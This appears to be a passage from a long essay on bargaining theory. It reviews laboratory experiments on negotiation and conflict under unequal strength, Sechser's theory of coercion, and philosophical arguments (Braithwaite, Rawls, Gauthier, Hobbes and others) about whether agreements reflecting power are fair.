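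Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that lose-lose agreements are widespread. People often failed to realise that they wanted the same thing. Sometimes they realised it but still settled for something worse for both, so correcting their beliefs would not always prevent such agreements.

Negotiation researchers often blame these outcomes on the "fixed-pie" assumption, the belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. In the land-and-water example, if A assumes that B also cares more about the land, A has no reason to suggest exchanging water for land. Dividing everything 80–20 then seems reasonable, even though it gives up all the gains from trade. A proportional split makes this mistake easy because the parties can apply it to each good without asking what the other side wants.

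Strategic lies can lead to the same result. In the last section, A gained by pretending to value the land and water equally. If B did the same, the two would seem to have nothing to trade, and an 80–20 division of each good would look as efficient as any other.

Other research also points to people's judgments as a cause of poor agreements. In *Negotiation behavior and outcomes*, Thompson (1990) reviewed earlier studies and concluded that negotiators' judgments are biased, that these biases go along with inefficient agreements, and that personality seems to matter little.

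The way people organise a negotiation can help them avoid outcomes that are worse for both. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996) found in *Team negotiation* that the two sides earned more in total when at least one was a team instead of a single person. They exchanged more information, understood each other's interests better, and found more trades and shared interests. Teams of friends did worse at this than teams whose members were not friends.

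Some people want an agreement so much that they accept one when they should walk away. *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* reports experiments in which people were more likely to choose an option that was bad for them when it was labeled "Agreement" instead of "Option A", and more likely to avoid a good option when it was labeled "Impasse". In a face-to-face negotiation, a substantial proportion accepted a deal worse than their best alternative. Some pairs in the "nuclear option" experiment made a similar mistake.

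## What do people and states do when one side is stronger?

The theory predicts that the stronger side will get more by a specific amount, and that the two sides will settle without a fight if neither is hiding anything. Experimenters can test both predictions by telling people their odds of winning and letting them bargain over real money. The trucking game could not be used to test them this way, because having a gate on the road does not give a player a known chance of winning.

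### Bargaining with announced odds

In one experiment, 144 students at the University of Virginia bargained in pairs over $10. The first player demanded part of the money, and the second could accept or make a counteroffer. If the second player made a counteroffer, only $9 was left to divide, and the first player could accept the counteroffer or fight. A ten-sided die decided the fight, the winner got the $9, and each side paid $2 for fighting. The first player's chance of winning was 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent, and both players knew it. Each student played ten rounds and changed partners every round. The odds changed once, after the fifth round.

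Rational players would reason backward from the end of the game. With an 80 percent chance of winning, the first player expects 0.8 × 9 − 2 = $5.20 from a fight. The students could only name whole dollars, so the second player can prevent a fight with a counteroffer that gives the first player $6, and keep $3. Knowing this, the first player should demand $7 at the start and offer the second $3. By the same reasoning, the first demand should be $1, $3 or $5 when the chance of winning is 20, 40 or 60 percent. Each extra ten percentage points is worth a dollar, as it would be under a proportional split of the $10, and nobody should ever fight.

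The students demanded more when their odds were better, but the increase was smaller than predicted. First players with weak odds asked for too much. Second players asked for too little in their counteroffers and varied those demands too little with the odds. About a quarter of all encounters ended in a fight, although fighting reduced the pair's total from $10 to $5. Fights happened at every level of asymmetry with no clear trend, except that in the later rounds they became more common when the first player had an 80 percent chance of winning.

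One explanation is that people make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. A *quantal response* model turns this idea into a formula. If accepting an offer is worth a to a player and fighting is worth f on average, then:

chance of accepting = e^(λa) / (e^(λa) + e^(λf))

The number λ measures how precisely people choose. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and when λ is large they almost always take the better option. A λ of about 1.11 best fits the choices in the last five rounds. A player with that λ takes the better of two options 75 percent of the time if it is worth a dollar more, but only 53 percent if it is worth ten cents more.

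Small mistakes of this kind change what everyone else should do. A first player with a 20 percent chance of winning would lose 20 cents on average by fighting, so a perfectly rational one would accept even an offer of $0. In the model, this player accepts a $0 offer only 56 percent of the time, but accepts a $1 offer 79 percent of the time. The second player therefore does slightly better by offering $1 than by offering nothing. Since the weak player can expect to get about $1 at the end, it also makes sense for that player to demand more than $1 at the start.

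With a single parameter, the model reproduces demands that change too little with the odds of winning, and roughly the right number of fights. It does not reproduce the late rise in fighting at 80 percent, and the first players demanded slightly less than it predicts. The errors were not largest at 20 and 80 percent, which counts against another possible explanation, that people's tendency to overweight small probabilities could make the weaker side too bold.

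### The pull of an equal division

Some experiments leave out the fight and pay each player a known amount if the talks fail. This makes the theory easier to test, because the players don't have to judge a gamble. If the players divide a sum of 1 and care only about money, all four standard solutions give A a share of 1/2 + (d_A − d_B)/2, where d_A and d_B are the fallback payments. A's settlement should therefore rise by 50p for each £1 added to A's fallback and fall by 50p for each £1 added to B's.

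In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) found that people responded to changes in what each side would get without a deal only about half as much as standard theory predicts. Moderately higher stakes made no difference, and neither did experience. Risk aversion cannot explain the result, and a quantal response model had mixed success at best. A simple model in which people also care about the other player's payoff did better.

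A later experiment tested whether the possibility of an equal division kept people from making full use of a stronger bargaining position. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), 176 students at the University of Aberdeen bargained over £10 after earning their own fallback payments, at 15p for each string of letters they translated into numbers. One player in each pair got shorter strings. In about a quarter of the pairs, one player's fallback ended up above £5, so that player would have lost money by agreeing to an equal division.

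Half of the sessions used a game in which both players made demands at the same time and got their fallbacks if the demands added up to more than £10. In the other half, players could exchange proposals for two minutes. The table shows how strongly the agreed shares responded to the fallbacks, as a percentage of the predicted response.

| | Neither fallback above half | One fallback above half |
|---|---|---|
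| Simultaneous demands | 25% | 72% |
| Two minutes of proposals | 68% | 87% |

The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from 100 percent. When neither fallback was above half, equal divisions made up 54 percent of the agreements reached through simultaneous demands and 42 percent of those reached through proposals. When one fallback was above half, those shares were 5 and 8 percent.

These numbers fit neither the standard solutions nor Powell's result, in which strength affects the terms only if the stronger party would otherwise prefer to fight. Under the standard solutions, every cell would be 100 percent. Under Powell's logic, the left column would be 0 and the right column 100. Strength mattered most when the stronger player could credibly reject half, but it also mattered when rejecting half would have left that player worse off, especially if the players had time to haggle.

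Players who named their demands simultaneously had good reason to stay near half, because they could not see the other's demand and half was an obvious guess. Only 62 percent of these pairs reached an agreement, compared with 80 percent of pairs who could exchange proposals. Part of what looks like fairness may therefore be caution, and Anbarci and Feltovich do not try to separate the two.

The setting can make people even more generous. Anbarci and Feltovich describe an experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer (1982) in which players met face to face and those who agreed had to sign a record sheet together. Many split the money equally even when one of them could have had about 80 percent of it by refusing. It is hard to know how far this applies to parties who dislike each other or who answer to someone else for the result.

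In all of these experiments, two parties must both agree. In a larger group that decides by majority, a good fallback can hurt the member who has it, because the others may leave out whoever would need the largest share to agree. Researchers at the University of Nottingham show that a party's payoff always rises with its fallback under a unanimity rule but can fall under a majority rule.

### Which solution do people come closest to?

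When the Pareto frontier is straight, the four solutions coincide, so an experiment cannot tell them apart. In *Bargaining under liquidity constraints*, Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2025) had a buyer and a seller negotiate over how much the seller would produce and how much the buyer would pay, and they bent the frontier by limiting the buyer's money. If the buyer has plenty of money, the two can agree on the efficient amount and use the price to divide the gains however they like. If not, the only way to give the buyer more is for the seller to produce more for the same money, which becomes steadily less worthwhile, so the frontier bends.

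To see how far apart the predictions can be, suppose q units are worth 20√q to the buyer and cost the seller q. A buyer with enough money would get 100 units for 150, and each side would gain 50. Now suppose the buyer has only 62.50 and spends all of it.

| Solution | Units produced | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 25 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Nash | 33 | 52 | 30 |
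| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 33 | 53 | 29 |

Duffy and colleagues compared Nash's solution with Kalai's 1977 solution, allowing for one side to be the better bargainer. When money was plentiful, they estimated that the two sides had equal bargaining power, which makes Kalai's solution the same as split-the-surplus. When money was short, Kalai's solution fit the results better than Nash's.

Steinerberger cites this experiment as evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but that does not follow, despite the shared name. In the example above, Kalai–Smorodinsky is almost the same as Nash, and split-the-surplus differs from both. A simpler reading is that people compare their gains in money and try to make them equal. This is easy when both sides can see the gains in pounds or euros, but states bargaining over a province have no such common unit.

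### When players have to fight for themselves

Fixed fallbacks and dice leave out the effort that goes into a real fight. In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015), players who failed to agree had to compete for the prize. Each chose how much effort to buy, and a player's chance of winning was their share of the total effort, the same rule that Skaperdas uses for arms. The stronger player paid 4 points per unit of effort and the weaker player 5 in the nearly equal pairs, compared with 2 and 7 in the very unequal pairs. If both played their best, the stronger player would win 56 percent of fights in the nearly equal pairs and 78 percent in the very unequal ones.

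The main experiment had 288 participants in Munich, who played 30 rounds with changing partners and roles. The prize was 549 points, worth about €11. In half the sessions, the computer proposed a division that both players had to accept to avoid a fight. In the other half, the players made demands simultaneously and fought if those demands were incompatible.

The computer proposed splits of 305 to 244 for the nearly equal pairs and 427 to 122 for the very unequal ones. These splits match both the predicted odds and the standard solutions, which coincide because both sides should spend the same amount on fighting in this kind of contest. The experiment can therefore test whether people accept a division on which both rules agree, but not whether they prefer the proportional split to the standard solutions.

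Often they did not. The table gives the percentage of encounters that ended in a fight.

| | Nearly equal strength | Very unequal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Computer proposes the division | 34% | 36% |
| Players name their own demands | 27% | 53% |

Political scientists have long argued over whether war is more likely between equals or unequals. In theory, the balance of power should make no difference, since the terms of a bargain can adjust to the odds of winning. The top row fits this theory, but the bottom row suggests that inequality makes fighting more likely when the parties have to work out the terms themselves.

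When the computer proposed the terms, the weaker player was usually the one who refused. In the very unequal pairs, weaker players turned down 33 percent of the proposals and stronger players 9 percent. By refusing, the weaker player gave up 122 points for a fight worth about 27 if both sides played their best. Herbst and colleagues suggest that some people mind being behind, and a fight was the only way to finish ahead. Biologists describe a similar "desperado effect", in which a weak animal fights because it will always lose out if it always gives way.

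Misjudgment may also have played a part. Players could test different levels of effort in an on-screen calculator, and their entries suggest that weaker players in the very unequal pairs put their chance of winning at about 42 percent, compared with a predicted 22 percent. Not everyone used the calculator, so this is only weak evidence. In later rounds, weaker players refused only about 20 percent of the proposals, which also suggests that some of the early refusals came from inexperience.

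In a further treatment with 72 new participants, the computer proposed an almost equal division, 275 to 274, to pairs of nearly equal strength, and 37 percent of encounters still ended in a fight. Stronger players refused 35 percent of the time, up from 9 percent, while refusals by weaker players fell from 30 percent to 8 percent. People evidently disagree about whether a slight advantage should count, so any fixed proposal offends someone.

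When players name their own demands, these opinions clash only if a strong player who wants more than half meets a weak player who insists on half. If the refusal rates measure how common each type is, this would happen in about 10 percent of the nearly equal pairs. The actual rate of conflict was 27 percent, so differing opinions about fairness can't explain all of it.

In nearly equal pairs that agreed on their own demands, the stronger player received 269 points on average and the weaker 268. In very unequal pairs, the stronger received 312 and the weaker 178, and the remaining 59 points went unclaimed. The stronger players got 64 percent of what the pair divided. The weight γ from the discussion of arming is 0 if strength doesn't count and 1 under the proportional split. Among pairs that agreed, γ was about 0 when strength was nearly equal and about 0.5 when it was very unequal. If two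 sides behaved like this, a small lead in arms would gain the stronger side little in bargaining.

In the very unequal pairs, the stronger players gained nothing by agreeing. They averaged 318 points when they fought and 312 when they settled. The weaker players averaged 3 points when they fought and 178 when they settled, so the whole surplus went to them. This may be partly why over half of these pairs fought. The stronger player would do better to fight than to accept an equal division, so an equal division was no longer an obvious point to agree on, and the players found no other.

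Herbst and colleagues displayed the 427–122 division as a suggestion while the players chose their demands. The suggestion hardly helped, and 51 percent of these pairs still fought. When the players could only accept or refuse the same division, conflict fell to 36 percent. A mediator between very unequal parties may therefore prevent more conflict by limiting them to accepting or refusing a division than by suggesting one. The experiment suggests letting nearly equal parties make their own demands.

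### Does war follow when benefits and strength don't match?

Powell's model suggests that war becomes more likely as the division of benefits departs from the division of strength, whether or not the two sides are equally strong. A state with an 80 percent chance of winning, and a cost of fighting equal to 10 percent of the benefits in dispute, expects a war to be worth 70 percent of those benefits. It has a reason to attack if it holds only half of them, but not if it already holds 75 percent. Equally matched states can be just as dangerous to each other. With the same cost of fighting, each expects a war to be worth 40 percent of the benefits, so a state that holds only 30 percent has a reason to attack. If everyone knew the costs of fighting, the other side would concede enough to prevent a war, but otherwise it may concede too little.

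Herbst and colleagues deliberately created such mismatches. They took the division meant for very unequal players, 427 to 122, and proposed it to nearly equal ones. The weaker players refused 62 percent of the time, up from 30 percent. They also proposed the division of 305 to 244 to very unequal players, and the stronger ones refused 45 percent of the time, up from 9 percent. Fights became more common in both cases, although the increase for very unequal players was statistically clear only in the later rounds.

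A very strong player who turned down 305 points could expect slightly more from fighting, as Powell's model requires. But a nearly equal player who turned down 122 points could expect only about 108 from a fight. These nearly equal players were not dissatisfied in Powell's sense, and probably refused because they resented getting so much less than someone barely stronger. In an experiment by Ke and co-authors that Herbst and colleagues cite, conflict between equally strong players rose from 24 to 55 percent when the proposed split was 70–30 instead of equal. So a mismatch between strength and benefits leads to more conflict in the laboratory, but partly for reasons that Powell's model leaves out.

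The Virginia experiment offers a weaker hint in the same direction. Every pair started with $3 assigned to the first player and $7 to the second. The late rise in fighting came when the first player had an 80 percent chance of winning, which was when the odds differed most from the starting split. But Powell's hypothesis is about parties who can keep what they have, and players in this game could not keep their original $3 and $7 by refusing an offer.

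Expectations about the future also seem to matter. In a laboratory game of rivalry, where players could accept the status quo or challenge each other, conflict was most common when economic prospects were declining and least common when they were improving.

Testing the hypothesis on states is much harder. A researcher would have to estimate each side's prewar chance of winning from things like the size of armies and economies. These are poor guides to morale, surprise or a general's ability, and the leaders involved may have judged the odds quite differently, as the Russians and Japanese did in 1904. Benefits are even harder to measure, because two states may divide territory, trade and influence, and value each differently. A researcher who measures both the odds and the benefits badly could miss a real link between mismatch and war.

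Cause and effect can also run both ways. A state that expects a war will arm for it, and states that have settled their disputes may let their armies shrink. In the laboratory, the experimenter decides who is strong and who gets what, so neither problem arises. But losing a fight there costs a student a few euros, nobody dies, and no player has to justify a concession to voters or generals. The experiments are good evidence that a mismatch can cause conflict among people who know the odds, but they can't show how much of the history of war it explains.

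### Why a strong state's threats can fail

Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, argues that powerful states may be no more successful than weaker ones at getting their way without fighting, and may even be less so, because strength tempts them to ask for more. In his model, a state demands part of something that another state owns, without knowing how determined the owner is. The owner either gives in or fights a winner-take-all war.

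The numerical example from the last section shows how this can happen. A had a 0.8 chance of winning and would lose 0.1 by fighting. B would lose somewhere between 0 and 0.2, and only B knew how much. A's best demand was 0.85, which carried a 25 percent risk of war. If A becomes so strong that it would lose only 0.04 by fighting, its best demand rises to 0.88 and the risk of war to 40 percent.

In this example, the risk of a fight depends on how A becomes stronger. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and nothing else changes, its best demand rises from 0.65 to 0.85. B is also willing to concede 0.2 more, so the risk stays at 25 percent. If A instead becomes stronger because fighting would do it less damage, it is more willing to risk a fight.

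Sechser also predicts, against the usual view, that threats succeed more often when the challenger believes the target is determined, because the challenger then asks for less. For example, if A learns that B's cost of fighting is at most 0.1, A does best to demand 0.80, which B always accepts.

Sechser's main illustration is Stalin's 1939 campaign against Finland, discussed earlier as an example of a concession that could shift power. Besides islands, Stalin demanded a naval base on the Hankö peninsula, the use of Finnish ports and a new border near Leningrad. His negotiators spent months trying to find out how much Finland would give up, at one point going over a map and asking about one island after another. The Finns saw what they were doing and refused to cooperate.

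Stalin moderated some of his demands, but he did not believe Finland would resist, and he passed up several chances to accept a smaller deal. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ended up giving up more land than the Soviets had first demanded. The case fits the argument well, but Sechser chose it as an illustration, and he describes his broader historical data as only suggestive.

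Sechser counts a threat as successful only if the target gives in without a war, so he classes Stalin's threat as a failure even though the Soviet Union got the land. He also counts the American threat against Iraq in 1990 and 1991 as a failure, because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait and American forces had to drive it out, which took six weeks. This definition is sensible, since threats are meant to avoid fighting, but it means that a poor record of threats does not show that strength brings no advantage. In the numerical example, when A's cost of fighting falls, its threats fail more often, yet its average payoff rises from about 0.81 to 0.83.

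Counting threats also leaves out disputes in which nobody needed to make one. A weak state that expects to lose may give way in private or never raise its claim, and historians may not record a crisis. Recorded threats come disproportionately from cases where the weaker side was unusually stubborn or the stronger side made unusually large demands. A dataset of these threats will therefore tend to understate how often stronger states get their way without one, and it will miss the agreements that would best show how closely peaceful terms follow the odds of winning a fight.

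## Is a bargain fair if it reflects strength?

Even if strength brings better terms, those terms may not be fair. Players in the last section's experiments disagreed about whether an advantage should count, and so do philosophers. Part of the philosophers' disagreement is over what "fair" means.

### Four tests of a fair agreement

In the running example, A has a 0.8 chance of winning, fighting would cost each side 0.1, and the two settle on 80 percent for A and 20 percent for B. Someone who asks whether this is fair could mean any of the following:

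- **Acceptable:** do both parties prefer the agreement to a fight?
- **Symmetric:** does the rule behind it treat their gains alike, so that parties in interchangeable positions would gain equally?
- **Uncoerced:** did both parties agree without giving in to a threat?
- **Just:** does the result meet an outside standard, such as equality, need or rightful ownership?

The 80–20 division is acceptable, and it is symmetric because each party gains 0.1 over fighting. If B agreed only because A's army was waiting at the border, the agreement was coerced. Whether it is just depends on facts that the model leaves out, such as who lived in the province before the dispute.

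An agreement can benefit both sides, be free of coercion, or be fair without meeting all three conditions. Handing over a wallet at knifepoint may be better for both people than a struggle, but the robber coerced the victim. A boat owner who charges a drowning swimmer their life savings for a rescue did not cause the danger, so arguably this is not coercion, but most people would call the price unfair. A treaty that returned stolen land might be just but unacceptable to a thief who could keep the land by force.

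### Two musicians and 43 evenings

Braithwaite (1955) was the first philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem of fairness, in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. In his example, Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live next door and can hear each other play. They need to decide who plays on which evenings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their preferences as follows.

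| | Luke's payoff | Matthew's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Each man would most like to play alone. But Luke prefers silence to both playing at once, while Matthew prefers the noise to silence. Braithwaite took the noise as the disagreement point. Since it is Luke's worst outcome but not Matthew's, Matthew has what philosophers call a threat advantage.

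Braithwaite wanted to give the two men equal gains over the noise, which requires a common unit for their payoffs. Suppes's 1958 review of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* explains how Braithwaite chose one. A player can choose a cautious strategy, which guarantees him as much as possible, or a limiting strategy, which keeps the other's payoff as low as possible. Braithwaite assumed that each man would benefit equally by switching from the cautious strategy to the limiting one while the other stayed cautious. With the payoffs in the table, this means multiplying Matthew's numbers by 1.2.

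If Luke plays on a fraction s of the evenings and Matthew on the rest, their gains are:

- for Luke: s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2
- for Matthew: 1.2 × [2s/9 + (1 − s) − 1/9] = 1.2 × (8 − 7s)/9

The gains are equal when s = 17/43, so out of every 43 evenings Luke plays on 17 and Matthew on 26.

The result depends heavily on the choice of solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, the Nash solution would give Luke only one evening in 14, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give him four in 11, which is close to Braithwaite's division. Suppes admired Braithwaite's attempt to apply mathematics to a moral problem. But he noted that Braithwaite defended his unit almost entirely with intricate geometry, and doubted that this would do much to persuade the musicians.

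The disagreement point, where both men play at once, is also questionable. Each man would rather stay silent if the other is going to play, so they would both play only to carry out threats that each would prefer to drop. By Diffractor's test of a sincere fallback, discussed earlier, this outcome should not count as the disagreement point.

### Rawls on threat advantage

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, changed the instruments in Braithwaite's example to show what he thought was wrong with the approach. Suppose Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays his violin sonatas. Matthew then has nothing to gain from an agreement because he can already have his favourite outcome every evening. Under Braithwaite's analysis, it would be fair for him to play as often as he likes. Rawls concluded that the analysis lacks a morally acceptable status quo. A theory of bargaining cannot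 explain fairness if it takes people's preferences and circumstances as given.

Rawls makes the same point about trial by combat. Combat ranks competing claims, because some people win and others lose, but people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling claims by force and cunning. He therefore writes that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". A just ranking has to rest on relevant facts about people that do not depend on their social position or their ability to intimidate others.

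One can accept this objection to treating the bargain as fair and still expect the bargain to be made. Matthew may well get 26 evenings, and a mediator may have good reason to propose that number if Matthew would otherwise play every night.

Rawls instead imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, abilities, strength or aims. As Binmore (2007) describes it, advantages seem from behind the veil to be assigned by lottery, and "devil take the hindmost" becomes an unattractive principle because anyone might draw the worst ticket.

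A fair starting point does not determine which agreement to choose. Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls compares social arrangements with an equal division of income and wealth. Suppose an equal division would give two groups 10 each, because people would have little reason to acquire skills or work hard. One tax policy would give the worse-off group 20 and the better-off group 30. A second would give them 18 and 45, respectively.

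Both policies are better for everyone than equality. Rawls favours the first, which does the most for the worse-off. He argues that society can move away from equality as long as everyone gains, but should stop when further gains for one group would make the other worse off. Otsuka replies that we could instead compare equality with the second policy first. Everyone gains from that move too, and the better-off group would then lose 15 if we moved to the first policy. Otsuka still defends Rawls's principle, but thinks it needs a different argument, one that considers how well off particular people could have been.

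Removing threats from the starting point still leaves a bargaining problem, because people who agree to begin from equality can disagree about who should get most of the gains.

### Gauthier's uncoerced starting point

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to derive morality from rational bargaining without letting people profit from coercion. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he proposed that the parties start from what each would have if neither had benefited by making the other worse off. They then bargain over the gains from cooperating. For two parties, his bargaining rule is the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

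Suppose A and B would each produce 50 a year if left alone. A raids B every year and takes 30, of which it spends 10 on raiding, so A has 70 and B has 20. If the raids stopped, they could also trade, and would have 120 in total. The table shows what each would have if they divided the gains equally from each starting point.

| Starting point | A begins with | B begins with | A ends with | B ends with |
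|---|---|---|---|---|
| The raids continue | 70 | 20 | 85 | 35 |
| There were never any raids | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

Gauthier rejects the agreement in the first row because it turns the proceeds of raiding into a permanent claim. He also argues that such agreements are unstable. In his parable, slave owners notice that coercion is expensive and offer to free their slaves if they will keep serving voluntarily. Both groups would benefit from ending the coercion. But once the chains and whips are gone, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving.

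Gauthier's starting point leaves some advantages in place. If A could produce 80 without interfering with anyone, and B only 20, they would start bargaining from 80 and 20. Rawls would object that A's talents may be as much a matter of luck as having an army.

In the raiding example, A gets 60 from the agreement Gauthier would approve, but 70 by continuing to raid. The agreement is uncoerced but not acceptable to A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier holds that rational people keep agreements when they expect others to do the same and when they gain compared with a situation in which nobody shows restraint. Taken literally, this gives A no reason to stop. Gauthier could reply that nobody would willingly cooperate with a known raider, but that gives A a reason to stop only if the lost cooperation is worth more than the raids bring in.

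The political philosopher Brian Barry saw a general problem for theories that explain justice as an agreement for mutual advantage. If people act justly because it benefits them, the starting point for the bargain has to reflect what they could get without an agreement, including what they could take by force. If the theory rules out force on moral grounds, it assumes an idea of justice that it was supposed to explain. Barry concluded that justice should rest on impartiality instead of bargaining power.

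Barry also thought that Braithwaite and many of his critics should have tried to fairly divide the musicians' opportunities to play, rather than their satisfaction. One simple way is to give each man half the evenings, whatever he feels about noise or silence. Matthew would then no longer get extra time for tolerating a racket.

Ken Binmore, an economist with his own theory of the social contract, makes the opposite objection to Gauthier. He thinks an agreement can last only if each person has a reason to keep it once the others do, and that people cannot simply choose to be bound by their promises. He therefore starts from the existing state of society, however people arrived at it. In his theory, fairness only helps people choose among the arrangements that could last. Binmore also thinks the standards people use to compare their gains adapt over time to the balance of power, so a fairness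 norm may eventually give roughly what open bargaining would have given.

Gauthier's rule is also hard to apply to a disputed province, because it depends on what each party would have if the other did not interfere. Either party would then have the whole province. An observer can call one side's claim coercive only after deciding who has a right to the land.

### Hobbes's case for equality between unequals

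Power can also support equality. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal by nature because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others. Someone who would win nine fights out of ten could still be killed while asleep. In the terms used here, Hobbes's point is more about what both people could lose than about the odds of winning. When both have the same amount at stake, a risk of mutual ruin makes the bargain more equal.

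Hobbes also argued that even if people are unequal, they should treat each other as equals for the sake of peace, because those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. Laboratory experiments offer some support for this, since weaker players often refused a division that favoured the stronger, even when refusing left them much worse off.

This equality extends only to those who can do harm or get help from someone who can. A country with nuclear weapons is much more vulnerable to another such country than to an unarmed island. Infants and future generations cannot threaten anyone. David Hume accepted a similar implication in the 18th century. He thought that if rational creatures were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, we would owe them kindness but not, strictly speaking, justice. Barry saw this kind of result as a reason to reject the whole approach.

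### What the symmetry axiom adds

The four bargaining solutions divide gains symmetrically, which can make them look like principles of fairness. The philosopher John Thrasher argues that symmetry is a substantive assumption that does not follow from rationality. Philosophers who use symmetry to find a single just bargain have therefore not derived justice from rational choice alone.

Without symmetry, the rest of Nash's axioms allow any solution that maximises a weighted product of the gains:

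(u_A − d_A)^β × (u_B − d_B)^(1 − β)

Here β is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and β = 1/2 gives the ordinary Nash solution. In the running example, where A can get between 0.7 and 0.9, the weighted version gives A 0.7 + 0.2β. A gets 0.86 if β is 0.8 and 0.74 if β is 0.2. Rational parties could settle at either value without violating any of Nash's other axioms.

One could instead defend symmetry as a moral principle, on the grounds that like cases deserve like treatment. This is reasonable, but the axiom considers only differences in people's options and payoffs. If those are the same for two people, it requires equal gains even if one is starving or made the thing they are dividing. If one has a better disagreement point because of an army, a symmetric solution leaves that advantage in place and adds equal gains for both.

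Weights could also stand for something other than power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes, Binmore found that a weighted version of split-the-surplus is equivalent to Aristotle's principle of distributive justice, which gives people shares in proportion to their merit. The formula works equally well if the weights measure need, effort or the size of an army, so choosing one of these requires a separate argument.

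Diffractor warns against calling a mathematical solution "fair", because the word brings in human ideas that the mathematics may not contain. For example, if a couple choosing a restaurant each rate every option from 0 for staying home to 1 for their favourite, a person who hardly cares about food counts as much as one who cares a lot. Fairness might require considering how strongly each of them feels, whereas bargaining solutions depend on what each would do without a deal. Diffractor uses a made-up word, "chaa", for a neutral settlement that even aliens willing to fight over resources might recognise. Such a settlement could prevent a war without being fair in the ordinary sense.

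The solutions also satisfy different conditions, all of which seem reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that no solution is clearly the best and that choosing one involves normative judgments. For example, a theorist who adopts the Nash solution accepts that a person can end up worse off when new options are added, even if all of them favour that person.

### Is weighting by power unavoidable?

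Tomasik claims that compromises are necessarily weighted by power. This is true of the minimum each party will accept, but not of how the parties divide the rest. Usher (2008) goes further in *Mysterious Bargaining*, arguing that theorists' models are too far from real bargaining to show what terms people will agree on, or even that they will agree at all.

The minimum itself depends on what happens if the talks fail, which people can sometimes decide in advance. Keep Braithwaite's unit and his rule of equal gains, but change the disagreement point:

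| If the musicians don't agree | Luke's evenings | Matthew's evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Both play | 17 | 26 |
| Each gets what he can guarantee alone | 22 | 21 |
| Neither plays | 26 | 17 |

The textbook *Making Good Choices* recommends starting from the best result each party can be sure of, whatever the other does, and the middle row uses that starting point. Without randomising, Luke can guarantee himself 1/6 by not playing, and Matthew can guarantee himself 1/9 by playing.

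The musicians' preferences are the same in all three rows. If their landlord forbids anyone to play without the neighbour's consent, silence becomes the disagreement point and Luke has the advantage, whereas Matthew has it if the landlord lets everyone play at any hour. Choosing between these rules means deciding whether a person has a right to make noise or a right to quiet, which is a moral question that can't be answered by applying a bargaining solution.

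Usher points out that bargaining normally depends on such rights. If people could demand a share of anything their neighbours owned, and each demand led to a compromise, they could keep making demands. Someone with a farm worth 100 who gave up half of what remained each time would have about 3 left after five rounds. People can haggle safely over a small matter because they have already agreed that most of what they own is not up for negotiation.

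Often no higher authority can stop one state from attacking another. If nobody can stop A, declaring that the bargain should start from equality does not change the 0.7 A expects from a war, and to that extent the bargain has to reflect power. Where courts, allies or shared norms can make aggression less rewarding, they can also lower the minimum A would accept.

### The strong party's case

A strong party can accept that its advantage is morally arbitrary and still argue that an agreement that ignores it might not last. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, studies how large a penalty a society needs to sustain a given division. Suppose two people are making something worth $1, and either can steal the unfinished product, worth $0.60. Neither will steal if the penalty is at least $0.60 minus the smaller of their two shares. An equal division therefore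 needs a penalty of $0.10, while an 80–20 division needs $0.40.

An equal division is the easiest to sustain in this example because the two people are equally able to steal. In the running example, however, A expects 0.7 from fighting and B expects 0.1. An equal division would hold only if A faced a further penalty of 0.2 for attacking, whereas a 70–30 division would need no penalty. If nobody could impose that penalty, a negotiator who insisted on an equal division might fail both to get one and to prevent a fight.

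The penalty in Tatur's model can also be the anxiety people feel when they break a norm they believe in. What can last therefore depends partly on what people consider just. If A's citizens thought that taking more than half was robbery, and would punish a government that did it, an equal division could hold without an outside enforcer. Telling them that strength inevitably decides such matters could weaken the restraint that makes equality possible. (Norms against threats can also reduce spending on arms, as discussed earlier.)

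One compromise is to choose the fairest agreement that both parties would keep. In the earlier square-root example, A would win 80 percent of fights and would accept any share of at least 64 percent. Someone behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being A or B, would value the possible outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Expected payoff behind the veil |
|---|---|
| Fight | 0.50 |
| 80–20 division | 0.67 |
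| 64–36 division | 0.70 |
| Equal division | 0.71 |

The equal division is slightly better than 64–36 if somebody can enforce it. Otherwise, 64–36 is almost as good and gives A no reason to fight. The proportional split is worse than both, even though A would accept it. Rawls would not consider the 64–36 division just simply because A might reject equality. He thinks principles of justice already give self-interest its proper weight, and that people cannot count it again because they dislike the result. But B might reasonably sign such an agreement without thinking it fair.

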